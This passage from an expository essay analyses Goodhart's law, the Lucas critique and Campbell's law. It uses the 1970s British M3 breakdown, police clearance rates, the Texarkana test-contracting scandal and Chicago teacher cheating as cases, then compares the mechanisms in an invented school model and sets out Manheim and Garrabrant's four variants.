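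After the reform, the clearing banks competed for market share by paying higher rates on large deposits and keeping lending rates down. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), explains that the most creditworthy companies could borrow at 1 percentage point above a bank's published base rate, and that base rates were slow to follow the money market. Several times in 1972 and 1973, the rate on large deposits rose above these companies' borrowing rate. A company could then borrow £1 million at 10%, deposit it at 10.5% and make £5,000 a year. Officials called this the "merry-go-round", and it raised M3 without financing any production.

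Special Deposits were meant to slow the growth of lending, but they further narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates. Banks that had to hand over funds tried to replace them by offering depositors higher rates, and their lending rates lagged behind. In a memo of 9 November 1973, Goodhart told the Bank's governors that deposit rates had risen relative to lending rates practically every time the banks came under pressure. Special Deposits caused some of these episodes, while others had causes such as money flowing out of the country.

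The Bank of England's *Commentary* (1973) for the first quarter records calls of 1% in November 1972 and 2% in December. Its *Commentary* (1973) for the third quarter records another call of 1% on 19 July, part of a set of measures that led to a sharp rise in interest rates. Companies returned to the merry-go-round in July and August.

An official study quoted by Goodhart put the growth of M3 over six months of 1973 at £3.7 billion, an annual rate of almost 30%. This was about £1 billion more than forecast, mainly because banks had lent more than expected. The study attributed perhaps a third of the difference to the merry-go-round and found that the underlying growth of credit was also much stronger than expected. Some of that growth may have come from companies that borrowed to preserve their deposits without making a profit on the exchange. But the government had also begun a "dash for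 growth", which would have raised lending in any case.

### What a constant gap conceals

Economists had not included the gap in their equations because the cartel had kept it constant. A simple version of the equation shows why this mattered. Let

*m* = *k* + *a*·*y* − *b*·*s*,

where *m* is the quantity of money, *y* is income, *s* is the gap between lending and deposit rates, and *b* is the effect of the gap. If *s* always equals some fixed value *s*₀, then

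*m* = (*k* − *b*·*s*₀) + *a*·*y*.

The part in brackets is a single constant. The data reveal its value, but not how much of it comes from *k* and how much from *b*. For example, three economies may have the same history under a gap of 2 points but respond very differently when the gap closes:

| Income *y* | Gap *s* | Money if *k* = 10, *b* = 0 | Money if *k* = 20, *b* = 5 | Money if *k* = 50, *b* = 20 |
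|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 110 | 2 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 120 | 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 130 | 0 | 75 | 85 | 115 |

In each economy, *a* is 0.5. An economist who had only the first three rows would fit *m* = 10 + 0.5*y* exactly and forecast 75 for the last row. The forecast is right only if the gap has no effect. When the gap changes, money shifts by −*b* times the change. A century of further data with the same gap would not help to estimate *b*.

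The same equation can describe the trouble with Special Deposits. Suppose that a call of size *q* reduces money directly by *g*·*q*, as the Bank intended, and also narrows the gap by *h*·*q*. The narrower gap adds *b*·*h*·*q* to the quantity of money, so the total change is

(*b*·*h* − *g*)·*q*.

If *b*·*h* is larger than *g*, a call for Special Deposits increases the quantity it is supposed to reduce. Under the cartel, the clearing banks could not bid for deposits, so *h* was zero and a call could only reduce that quantity. After 1971, nobody could tell from British data which effect would be larger.

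Evidence from Canada might have helped. Canada abolished its own bankers' cartel in 1967, and Hacche reports that over the next two years its measures of money behaved much as the British ones did after 1971. The Bank of England had a study of the Canadian reform in February 1971, before it published its plan. Even so, Goodhart writes that he and his colleagues did not foresee that the clearing banks would narrow the gap.

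### Broad money against narrow money

M1 is a natural comparison for M3 because it contained no deposit accounts, so a narrower gap should have had little effect on it. Hacche fitted equations for both to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. He then used them to forecast each of the next ten quarters and counted an error as significant if it was more than twice the equation's usual error.

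The M3 equation's forecasts were significantly too low in eight of the ten quarters, while the M1 equation made a significant error in two. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. The M1 equation had the larger usual error, 1.35% against 0.95%, so its forecasts could miss by more before Hacche counted them as failures. But that difference is far too small to explain such a divergence.

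The official figures in Hansard (1973), the record of Parliament, show the same pattern. In the year to mid-September 1973, M3 rose by 28.4% and M1 by 8.7%. The minister who gave the figures said that arbitrage by some large bank customers and the change from purchase tax to value added tax had inflated M3.

Hacche also split M3 by holder. Companies' holdings roughly doubled. Individuals' holdings stayed close to the forecast until early 1973, with one significant error in six quarters, and then began to outgrow it. The banks were competing mainly for large deposits, so we would expect companies to respond first and most. It is harder to explain why individuals' holdings began to outgrow the forecast later, and Hacche suggests only that individuals tend to be slow to adjust.

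He then tested the explanation more directly by adding the interest rate on large deposits to the equations, starting at the end of 1971. It had a significant effect, and the equations fitted better. In the earlier data, no deposit rate he tried had a significant effect. But the estimated effects of income and of other interest rates also changed, so the new variable did not account for the whole failure. The deposit rate also measures something slightly different from Goodhart's gap, because a higher rate can attract money from other investments even if nobody borrows in order to deposit.

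In March 1972, another Bank economist, L. D. D. Price, judged equations of this type accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". The M3 equation had by then been failing for about half a year.

### The Lucas critique

Inflation and unemployment illustrate Lucas's point that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose that workers settle their wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more people. A simple version is

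*u* = *n* − *c*·(*p* − *e*),

where *u* is unemployment, *n* is its normal rate, *p* is inflation, *e* is the inflation people expect and *c* is a positive constant. As long as *e* stays the same, years with higher inflation will also have lower unemployment. A government might try to use this pattern by raising inflation for good. Workers will come to expect it, *e* will catch up with *p*, and unemployment will return to *n*.

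The 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* adds two qualifications. First, a small policy change may not alter behaviour, because changing habits has costs, although many small changes can add up. Second, a long-established rule, such as the gold standard, is unlikely to cause major shifts in behaviour, because people have already adapted to it. Both qualifications also apply to Goodhart's law if the statistical relationship breaks down because people react to its use for control.

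In both the inflation equation and the money equation, a variable that was constant under the old policy begins to move under the new one. Lucas was concerned with one such variable, people's expectations about policy. The gap between interest rates was different because companies could see both rates, so they could use the merry-go-round without knowing or guessing the Bank's intentions.

Expectations did play some part in Britain. Goodhart notes that under the lending ceilings, companies that feared tighter credit would draw on their overdrafts before the banks could withdraw them. More pressure on the banks to lend less therefore gave customers more reason to borrow. Hacche thinks that some companies did the same after 1971, in case the ceilings returned, but could not estimate how much this added to M3.

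Goodhart considers his law more general than the Lucas critique, because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Once they announce a target, they want to show that they have met it. They may adjust their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate, and then claim success. The Lucas critique deals with how the public responds to policy, so it does not cover this kind of failure. Goodhart also suspects that his law became popular because it seemed simpler than Lucas's argument.

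Goodhart had taken part in something similar. In November 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates, and Goodhart produced a scheme within days. If a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a permitted rate, it would have to place part of the excess, perhaps 25%, with the Bank of England interest-free. Banks would then compete less hard for deposits.

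Goodhart expected most of the lost business to move to other lenders, with little effect on the economy. In his memo, he called the main aim "presentational". The recorded growth of money would fall, and he did not even consider it desirable for anything else to change. He writes that he composed the memo "in a deeply cynical spirit" and remains proud of it. The scheme, which the Bank's staff called the corset, began at the end of 1973 and operated for most of the time until 1980.

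M3 grew more slowly in early 1974, and Hacche thinks the corset contributed by encouraging companies to unwind the merry-go-round. To that extent, it removed a distortion. But to the extent that it pushed ordinary lending outside the banks, it created a new one, because M3 could now fall without any fall in spending.

### Did control cause the break?

The dates are evidence against the simplest reading of Goodhart's law, that a quantity's relationship with the goal collapses after the authorities start aiming at the quantity. M3 was already significantly above Hacche's forecast in the last quarter of 1971, immediately after the reform. The first call for Special Deposits under the new system came a year later. By January 1973, according to Hansard's *Money supply*, the government intended to bring the growth of money closer to that of the economy. Britain did not publish a target for money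 until 1976.

The regularity therefore began to fail before anybody put much pressure on M3. It had depended on the lending ceilings and the cartel, and it broke when the authorities removed them. The reform did change how they controlled credit, so the failure fits Goodhart's law if the law means that a relationship from one policy regime may not hold in the next. That claim is close to what Goodhart and Crockett wrote in 1970, and it is easier to defend than Goodhart's 1975 sentence.

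Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, blamed financial innovation more than targeting for the failure of the equations, and reported general agreement that it was the main cause. Deregulation and competition had led banks to pay market interest rates on more kinds of deposit, and people had moved their money in response. He still maintained that the equations had failed notoriously, "especially" for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. He added that some of the original estimates were less reliable than they had looked, and that nobody could say accurately how much each cause had contributed.

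The best evidence that targeting itself changes a statistical relationship comes from a 1985 study by Andersen, which examined several measures of money in a range of developed economies. In each country, the measure that the authorities targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures they did not target. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, which reports the study, takes this as a sign that people respond differently to a quantity once it becomes a target.

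That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. Central banks did not choose their targets at random. According to Goodhart, much of the discussion in the early 1980s was about which measure had the most predictable relationship with national income. If several measures are about equally reliable, the one with the best record has probably been the luckiest, and it is likely to do worse afterwards whether or not anybody uses it for control. Innovation may also affect a target differently from other measures because the target contains different kinds of deposit. Finally, a relationship can change without breaking down.

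Comparing M3 with M1 does not settle the matter either, because both explanations predict that M3 would fail first. M3 was the official index of money and the measure the government worried about, but unlike M1, it also contained the newly competitive deposits.

The same difficulty arises with the monetary base, or M0, which consists of cash and banks' reserves at the central bank. M0 was an official British target in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Goodhart thought it might have kept some of its power to predict. His law would explain this, because M0 was apparently not used for control: he wrote that he could not identify any decision since 1985 in which its growth had played a significant part. But the rival explanation fits equally well, because M0 was also the one measure on which competition had not yet forced anyone to pay interest.

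Goodhart and monetarist critics disagree about how badly M3 failed as a guide. Inflation peaked at over 25% in the years after the money boom, and the critics argued that M3 growth had been a fair warning. Goodhart still maintains that much of the extra money was artificial, but he accepts that there was an unsustainable boom and that monetary conditions contributed to it. He leaves open how much of the inflation came from money and how much from the oil shock and the indexing of wages to prices.

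In 1992 Goodhart complained that British officials had gone from treating broad money as almost infallible to ignoring it, just when its collapse was a strong sign that the recession would last. Strathern's wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, encourages the same overreaction. M3 had become too unreliable to serve as a target, but it could still be useful alongside other evidence.

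The remaining causal claim is narrower than Goodhart's law but well supported. Special Deposits worsened a break they had not started, because the Bank's attempt to restrain M3 moved the variable that the old equations had left out. The corset was a deliberate attempt to change the figure without changing the economy. In both cases, control damaged the relationship between money and income.

Neither case shows that every regularity will collapse when it is used for control. If officials had known the size of *b* and could have foreseen the change in the gap, they could have predicted much of the growth in M3 and allowed for it. A relationship can hold under control if the equation includes every condition that the control changes. But a central bank's economists can't detect the effect of a condition that has never varied in their data, so they have to find it by studying how banks and companies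 do business.

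## Campbell: an indicator used for decisions is corrupted, and corrupts what it measures

Campbell was concerned with people who care about a number because their pay, budget or reputation depends on it. The companies that upset the Bank of England's equations wanted cheap money, and few of them cared what happened to M3. Campbell's first law is that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. His second is that the same use distorts the activity the indicator is meant to measure. Either effect can occur without the other. A police force may falsify its records while solving crimes as well as ever, or its work may get worse while its records stay accurate.

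### From the stakes to the cheapest method

Campbell's cases share a mechanism, though he did not spell it out. Somebody makes money, jobs or power depend on a number. The people who would gain from a better number then look for ways to improve it, and they tend to choose whichever is easiest and least risky for them.

Suppose that the council pays the library's staff a bonus of *b* pence for each extra loan. They can earn it honestly by finding new readers, but this gets harder as they go on. The first extra loan takes 1 penny's worth of effort, the second 2 pence, and so on, so they will make *b* honest loans. They can also record renewals as new loans. This takes hardly any effort, but they dislike lying and might be caught, so they will make the *n*th false entry only if the bonus is at least 4 + *n*/2 pence. They make no false entries at a bonus of 4 pence or less, and 2(*b* − 4) at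 a higher one.

| Bonus (pence) | Honest extra loans | Cheap extra loans | Recorded increase | Benefit to readers if cheap loans are false | Benefit to readers if cheap loans spoil the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 10 | −2 |

In the last column, the low-effort method is to replace reference books with whatever circulates fastest. The resulting loans are real, but each is assumed to harm readers as much as an honest loan helps them.

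When the cheap loans are only false entries, readers keep gaining as the bonus rises, although at 10 pence more than half of the recorded increase is fictitious. When the cheap loans spoil the stock, readers benefit most from a bonus of 4 pence. Raising it further leaves them worse off, while recorded loans rise faster. Campbell's law therefore describes the more serious damage. Neither law applies if every cheap method costs more than the bonus pays, because a higher bonus then brings only more honest work.

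### Police records and employment offices

Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Drawing on a 1966 study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reported that officers under pressure failed to record some complaints and recorded others only after solving the case. Nobody else kept a record of complaints, so these evasions were hard to check. If a force hears of 100 burglaries and solves 20, its clearance rate is 20%. If it leaves 20 of the unsolved burglaries unrecorded, the rate rises to 25%, although it has solved no more cases.

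Plea bargaining could also raise the clearance rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries. Ten such confessions would raise the clearance rate in the example from 20% to 30%. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. This falsifies the record, but it does more harm to justice, because the burglar who admits to the most crimes gets the most lenient treatment and the police have no further reason to look for the real culprits.

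Employment offices are a purer example of the second law, because their figures could be accurate. Campbell took this case from the sociologist Peter Blau. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did little good. When managers instead counted the people placed in jobs, which was closer to the goal, the staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

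### The Texarkana contract

Campbell considered one case from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, especially clear. Schools there tried "performance contracting", which Robert Stake described in 1971, and hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, using teaching machines and individual instruction. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions that would appear on the final test.

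The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test, and that they had done so. This was a fair reading of a contract that had replaced the goal with a proxy, though most people thought it scandalous. The contractors did not need to alter answer sheets, because the children really did answer the questions. But Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both apply, because the answers were no longer evidence of what else the children knew, and memorizing them had taken up lessons in which the children could have been learning to read or calculate. Campbell noted that people were still arguing about a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests.

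Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. But when scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose that value and also distort education. This claim is closer to Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law than anything Goodhart wrote in 1975.

Campbell had also heard rumours of subtler tricks. A school could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. It could also admit only the lowest scorers to a programme. Some of them would have had a bad day and would do better next time without any help, but the school could credit the programme for their improvement.

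### Nails and body counts

Campbell cited Soviet factories, where planners had found the value, weight and number of products useful for summarizing output until they made these measures targets. Factories judged by weight then made only their heaviest product, such as the largest nails, while factories judged by number made the smallest. Those judged by value stuck to one product to avoid stopping production to retool. Planners could change the measure, but under each one factories produced a different surplus of goods that nobody needed.

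The American military introduced the body count in Vietnam as a reform, because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were enormous and impossible to verify. It decided to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to rate battalions, which gave soldiers a reason to kill more people and tempted them to count civilians as enemies. Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre. He offered no evidence about Calley's motives, so the case shows at most that the use of the count rewarded such killing.

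### Votes and the census

Most of these are stories of failure, which cannot show how often heavily used indicators stay sound. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal, but he offered one comparison. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had few, and people could easily have evaded them. Yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little. For decades the authorities had neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count.

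The comparison rules out the simple explanation that figures become corrupt only where safeguards are weak. But it covers two figures in one city, and Campbell judged them partly by reputation. His paper also contains a counterexample to the first law. He said the US cost-of-living index already had an established role in government decisions, yet he listed it among the indicators that seem fairly resistant to distortion.

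This is probably because the people who compile the index gain little from a high or low figure. Chicago's vote count was different because, as Campbell complained in his 1971 paper, the supposedly rival poll watchers at some polling places all belonged to the same party machine. Heavy use therefore corrupts an indicator only when somebody gains from a better figure and has a way to change it.

### Cheating in Chicago's classrooms

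Chicago's schools later provided a much better test. In their 2003 article *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. They had every answer that pupils in the third to seventh grades gave from 1993 to 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise or a fall the next year, as one would expect if the pupils had learned nothing lasting. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur by chance. Among classes with ordinary answer patterns, the two signs were only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt used that weak relationship to predict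 how many of the most suspicious classes would show both signs without any cheating, and treated the excess over this prediction as cheating.

This method indicates that staff cheated in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when the researchers altered answer sheets to test the method, it caught fewer than 60% of cases where they had corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes that had made gains of the same size honestly.

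In spring 2002, the school system let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The reading results, in points on the test's scale, were as follows.

| Classes | Gain since 2001 on the official test | Gain since 2001 on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Weak teaching, probably hidden by cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
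| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The average gain across the city on the official test was 14.3 points. The classes most likely to have cheated had reported gains twice as large, but on the retest their gains fell to slightly below that average. Classes with large gains that the researchers had judged honest kept those gains. This is strong evidence of cheating, because the researchers sorted the classes before they saw the retest results.

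Jacob and Levitt also tested whether higher stakes led to more cheating, the easiest way to raise scores. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below the average, one of these policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above the average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

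Cheating was also more likely when there was more to gain from it and when it was easier. When the share of pupils whose scores counted officially rose by 10 percentage points, cheating became about 20% more likely. It was about 50% more likely where teachers tested their own pupils. It was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where cheating required the answers to two different tests.

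These results support the first law, but they also show that this form of corruption was limited. Across all classes, neither policy had a statistically significant effect on cheating. The Chicago Reporter, describing an early version of the study, gave the researchers' estimate that cheating explained at most 10% of the city's gains between 1993 and 1999. Cheating could have made the scores of one class badly misleading while distorting the city's average only slightly.

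### Gains that other tests do not show

Legal coaching may distort scores more than cheating does, because many more teachers can do it. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. Its official test was a commercial one, which they called Test C, until 1986, when the district switched to another, Test B. In 1990 they gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for it.

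The district published scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 was the national average for a third-grader at that time of year and each 0.1 represented a month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The official median fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. But on Test C, the median in 1990 was only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. When both tests were scored against recent national norms, the gap between them was six months. One school was more than three years behind on Test C.

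Lack of effort on a test that did not count was probably not the explanation. The researchers gave some pupils another version of Test B a few weeks after the official one, and the scores matched to within a month. They also wrote a test that covered the same material as Test B but included open-ended questions. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics, even after the researchers used results from two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty.

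The evidence for reading was weaker. The median school's score on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that little evidence supports the claim that high stakes inflate scores. He lists this study first among that evidence and points out that it named neither the district nor the tests. That complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study without knowing which tests to use. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew for fear of the political risk. Phelps also thinks that researchers have wrongly dismissed deliberate cheating as a cause of inflated scores. But if altered answer sheets had inflated this district's scores, pupils would have done worse on the second version of Test B, which the researchers administered.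 They did equally well, which points to coaching for that kind of test, although the check covered fewer than 140 pupils in each subject.

Later comparisons use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's own test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP scores fell slightly.

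The broadest evidence comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three quarters of the improvement in state scores did not appear on NAEP. Earlier studies found a somewhat larger gap of 0.08, for 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and for four states in the 1990s.

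Campbell's laws would lead us to expect this gap, but reardon and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Each state designs its test around what its schools are supposed to teach, so pupils may really have learned things that NAEP does not cover. The gap was close to zero between 2011 and 2013, and state scores fell slightly further than NAEP scores between 2019 and 2022. Comparing states with higher and lower stakes would test more directly whether using scores for decisions causes the gap.

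The same reasoning applies outside schools. Suppose a health service dismisses managers whose ambulances arrive too late or whose emergency patients wait too long inside the hospital. An ambulance crew could write down an earlier arrival time, which would damage only the record. A hospital could keep patients in ambulances at the door until staff were free, so that the official wait began later. Its figures would be accurate under the rules, but patients would wait just as long, and those ambulances could not answer other calls.

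### What Campbell wanted done

Opponents of school testing often cite Campbell's law, but it does not support a general case against testing. The education historian Diane Ravitch used it to predict that federal testing policies would bring more cheating and a narrower curriculum, and that prediction does follow from the law. As a writer at the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, points out, however, Campbell never proposed to give up measurement. In 1971, he called for an "experimenting society" that would try out reforms, measure the results and move on when a reform failed. In 1976, he still complained that good evaluations were rare because officials resisted them.

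This was a problem for him because he expected corruption to get worse as evaluation became more common. Part of his answer was to reduce what the people involved had to lose. He wanted researchers to evaluate policies but refuse to evaluate individual administrators, teachers, pupils or welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but also admitted to "cowardice", because people whose careers were at risk could sabotage the research. He suggested that politicians stress the seriousness of a problem and promise to try a second policy if the first failed, so that they could accept an honest result. By 1971 he doubted that this would work, because a politician who admits uncertainty has to compete with rivals who do not.

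Campbell also proposed making cheating harder. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and the teachers' union had acted as a watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. Campbell wanted to make such checks permanent and to study why the census and the cost-of-living index resisted distortion. In the library example, an audit that raised the cost of a false entry by 6 pence would eliminate false entries at every bonus in the table, but it would do nothing about the reference books unless the auditors also looked at the shelves.

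Campbell had made more detailed proposals in 1971. Two contractors could each carry out half of a large study independently, which he thought would add 25–50% to the cost. Other researchers should have access to the data, and junior staff should be free to publish their disagreements. He suggested an official institute with 20 to 50 posts for people to reanalyse government studies, and a year's pay for researchers who lost their jobs. He also proposed an experiment in which researchers would copy the records of half the government agencies in Chicago and return a year later to see whether those agencies now kept better or worse records than the others.

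He saw elections as a model, because voter lists, rival poll watchers and recounts had developed in response to earlier fraud. He expected opinion surveys to need similar protection once they affected budgets, because local organizations would campaign for particular answers and residents might exaggerate their complaints to attract money.

Campbell also favoured using several imperfect indicators together, though he acknowledged Ridgway's doubts. This remedy makes most sense if the problem is incomplete measurement, which Koretz, as quoted by the Fordham Institute, considers a primary cause of Campbell's law. If a test covers only part of what pupils should learn, other measures can cover more of it. But people can falsify a complete measure as easily as an incomplete one.

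Evidence from Chicago's schools gives some support to Ridgway. The schools had four test scores for each class, but Jacob and Levitt found that a class was about 50 times as likely to show cheating on one test if staff had cheated on the other three as it was if those three showed no sign of cheating. The extra scores offered little protection because the same people could alter all of them. Outsiders exposed the cheating with a single score from a retest.

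## How the three mechanisms differ

The British money supply, the Texarkana contract and DDT have so little in common that comparing them directly would mostly show how banking, schools and insects differ, rather than how the mechanisms do. The mechanisms are easier to compare in an invented school, where each can act alone.

The school has 40 staff hours a week. It spends 20 on subjects covered by the official test and 12 on untested subjects, such as music and history, and keeps 8 in reserve. Each hour spent on tested subjects adds 2 points to the school's score, so the score is 40. Each hour of lessons, in any subject, produces one unit of learning, so learning is 32. The education authority sees the score but not the learning. In its past data, learning is 1.6 times the hours spent on tested subjects, because schools have always given untested subjects three hours for every five hours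 of tested ones.

### Three ways to raise the score

In Bateson's case, the head turns the reserve into lessons and divides them in the usual proportion, which gives 25 tested hours and 15 untested ones. The score rises to 50 and learning to 40, exactly as expected from the ratio. Then the building needs 6 hours of urgent repair. Every hour is now taken up by a lesson that the school cannot move at short notice, so nobody does the work, and each undone hour of repair causes the loss of 3 hours of lessons. Learning falls to 22. Under the old timetable, the reserve would have covered the repair and learning would have stayed at 32.

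The harm occurs because the hours are committed, not merely in use. If the head could cancel six lessons that morning, learning would be 34, still better than before. The reserve also reduces learning by 8 units in every quiet week and saves 10 in a week with a repair, so on average it is worth keeping only if repairs come in more than four weeks out of nine, or if the damage lasts. Bateson's argument is therefore strongest where a failure is long or permanent.

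In Goodhart's case, the head believes the authority's ratio and moves all 12 untested hours into tested subjects. The score rises to 64. With 32 tested hours, the ratio predicts learning of 51.2, but learning stays at 32 because the pupils have only swapped one kind of lesson for another. The ratio depended on a fixed proportion between the two kinds of lesson, much as the Bank of England's equation for broad money depended on a fixed gap between interest rates.

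In Campbell's case, the teachers' pay depends on the score and somebody leaks the test. The teachers spend 5 of the 20 tested hours drilling the leaked questions, which adds 30 points to the score. The other 15 hours add another 30, so the score is 60. The drill teaches nothing that lasts, and learning falls to 27. The authority takes 60 points as evidence of 30 tested hours and expects learning of 48.

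| | Old timetable | Bateson's case | Goodhart's case | Campbell's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested hours | 20 | 25 | 32 | 15, plus 5 of drill |
| Untested hours | 12 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Reserve | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | 40 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| Learning the authority expects | 32 | 40 | 51.2 | 48 |
| Actual learning | 32 | 40 | 32 | 27 |
| Learning in a week with the repair | 32 | 22 | 32 | 27 |

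### What an inspector would find

An inspector who gave pupils a test with new questions would find 30 points in Campbell's case, where the school reported 60. In Goodhart's case she would find all 64, because the pupils know the tested subjects. She would have to measure learning in music and history as well to discover that it had not risen overall. Those measurements would also expose Campbell's case, but without the new test she could not tell whether the cause was drilling or a bad forecast.

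Neither check helps in Bateson's case, because the score is genuine and learning is as high as the authority thinks. The measure works well even after the shock. If the lost lessons fall evenly on both kinds of subject, the score drops to 27.5 and the ratio correctly gives 22. The inspector could have seen the danger earlier only by counting the spare hours, or by holding a drill in which the school had to find six hours by the next day.

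| | Bateson | Goodhart | Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks | The capacity to absorb a shock | The relationship between score and learning | The score, the teaching or both |
| Must the people measured respond to the measure? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a perfect measure of present learning help? | No | Yes | Only if nobody could tamper with it |
| When the harm shows | At the next shock | When somebody compares learning with the forecast | When an outsider checks |
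| What reveals it | A count of spare hours, or a drill | Outcome data | An audit of the score |

The distinction between Goodhart's and Campbell's laws is less clear than the table suggests. If teachers move hours from music to mathematics because their pay depends on the score, Campbell would call that a distortion of the school's work, like the employment offices' neglect of their hardest cases, and an audit of the score would find nothing wrong. Yet the hours have moved exactly as they did in Goodhart's case. The two cases differ in what would reverse the change. The head in Goodhart's case wants her pupils to learn and has trusted a bad forecast, so she will change the timetable back once she sees the outcome data. The teachers may have known all along that the change wouldn't help pupils learn, so the same data may not persuade them to reverse it.

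Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, draws a similar line. He reads Goodhart's law as a warning about stand-ins for the hidden states of complex systems, and gives the thermostat as a counterexample to Strathern's wording. A thermostat both measures and targets the room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the owner wants. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure for anyone trying to eradicate smallpox. Davies treats gaming as a wider and more complicated problem, which targeting the right thing does not solve. He also thinks "teaching to the test" is a backwards description of not testing for the outcomes one wants. That description fits the head's mistake fairly well but fits the leaked questions badly, because someone could leak a test of every subject too.

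### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this happens.

The *regressional* variant needs only an imperfect measure. Let the proxy be *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal. Whoever selects for a high *M* also selects for lucky noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution around zero and are independent of each other, the expected goal for a given proxy is

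*M* · *v* / (*v* + *w*),

where *v* is the variance of the goal and *w* the variance of the noise. If luck varies as much as real quality, a school that scores 20 points above the average is probably only 10 points better. Manheim gives the example of height and basketball, where taller people tend to be better players but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Choosing by the proxy still beats choosing at random in this model. It just delivers less than the proxy promises, and no choice of an inexact measure avoids that.

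In the *extremal* variant, selection carries the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was an approximation that worked only over a limited range. A straight line may fit schools with 18 to 22 tested hours but fit badly at 32, when pupils are exhausted. In other cases, the process changes at a threshold. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, so its readings stop predicting damage when damage is greatest.

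The *causal* variant requires somebody to intervene. People who use a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that the windmills change the wind. Sometimes the intervention acts on a common cause of the goal and the proxy. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill, their marks may rise on two different tests, but a mark on one becomes a worse predictor of the mark on the other. An intervention can also change a link between goal and proxy, or the proxy alone, as when somebody alters the grades.

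The *adversarial* variant involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. The agent may exploit the measure without being offered a reward. Or the person in charge may offer one, and the agent may then manipulate the measure through a cause that nobody had considered. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

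Goodhart's case at the school is mainly causal, because the head's own timetable breaks the proportion the ratio rested on. It is also extremal if no school in the data taught 32 tested hours. Campbell's case is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant attach Campbell's name to the situation without rewards, but the Texarkana contractors, who earned money for each gain in the score, look much more like cobra breeders. The regressional variant has no close counterpart among the three mechanisms, because it requires nothing in the school to change. An authority that merely picks last year's best school will encounter it. People can also exploit it, as they did with some of the tricks Campbell had heard about, such as admitting only the lowest scorers to a programme.

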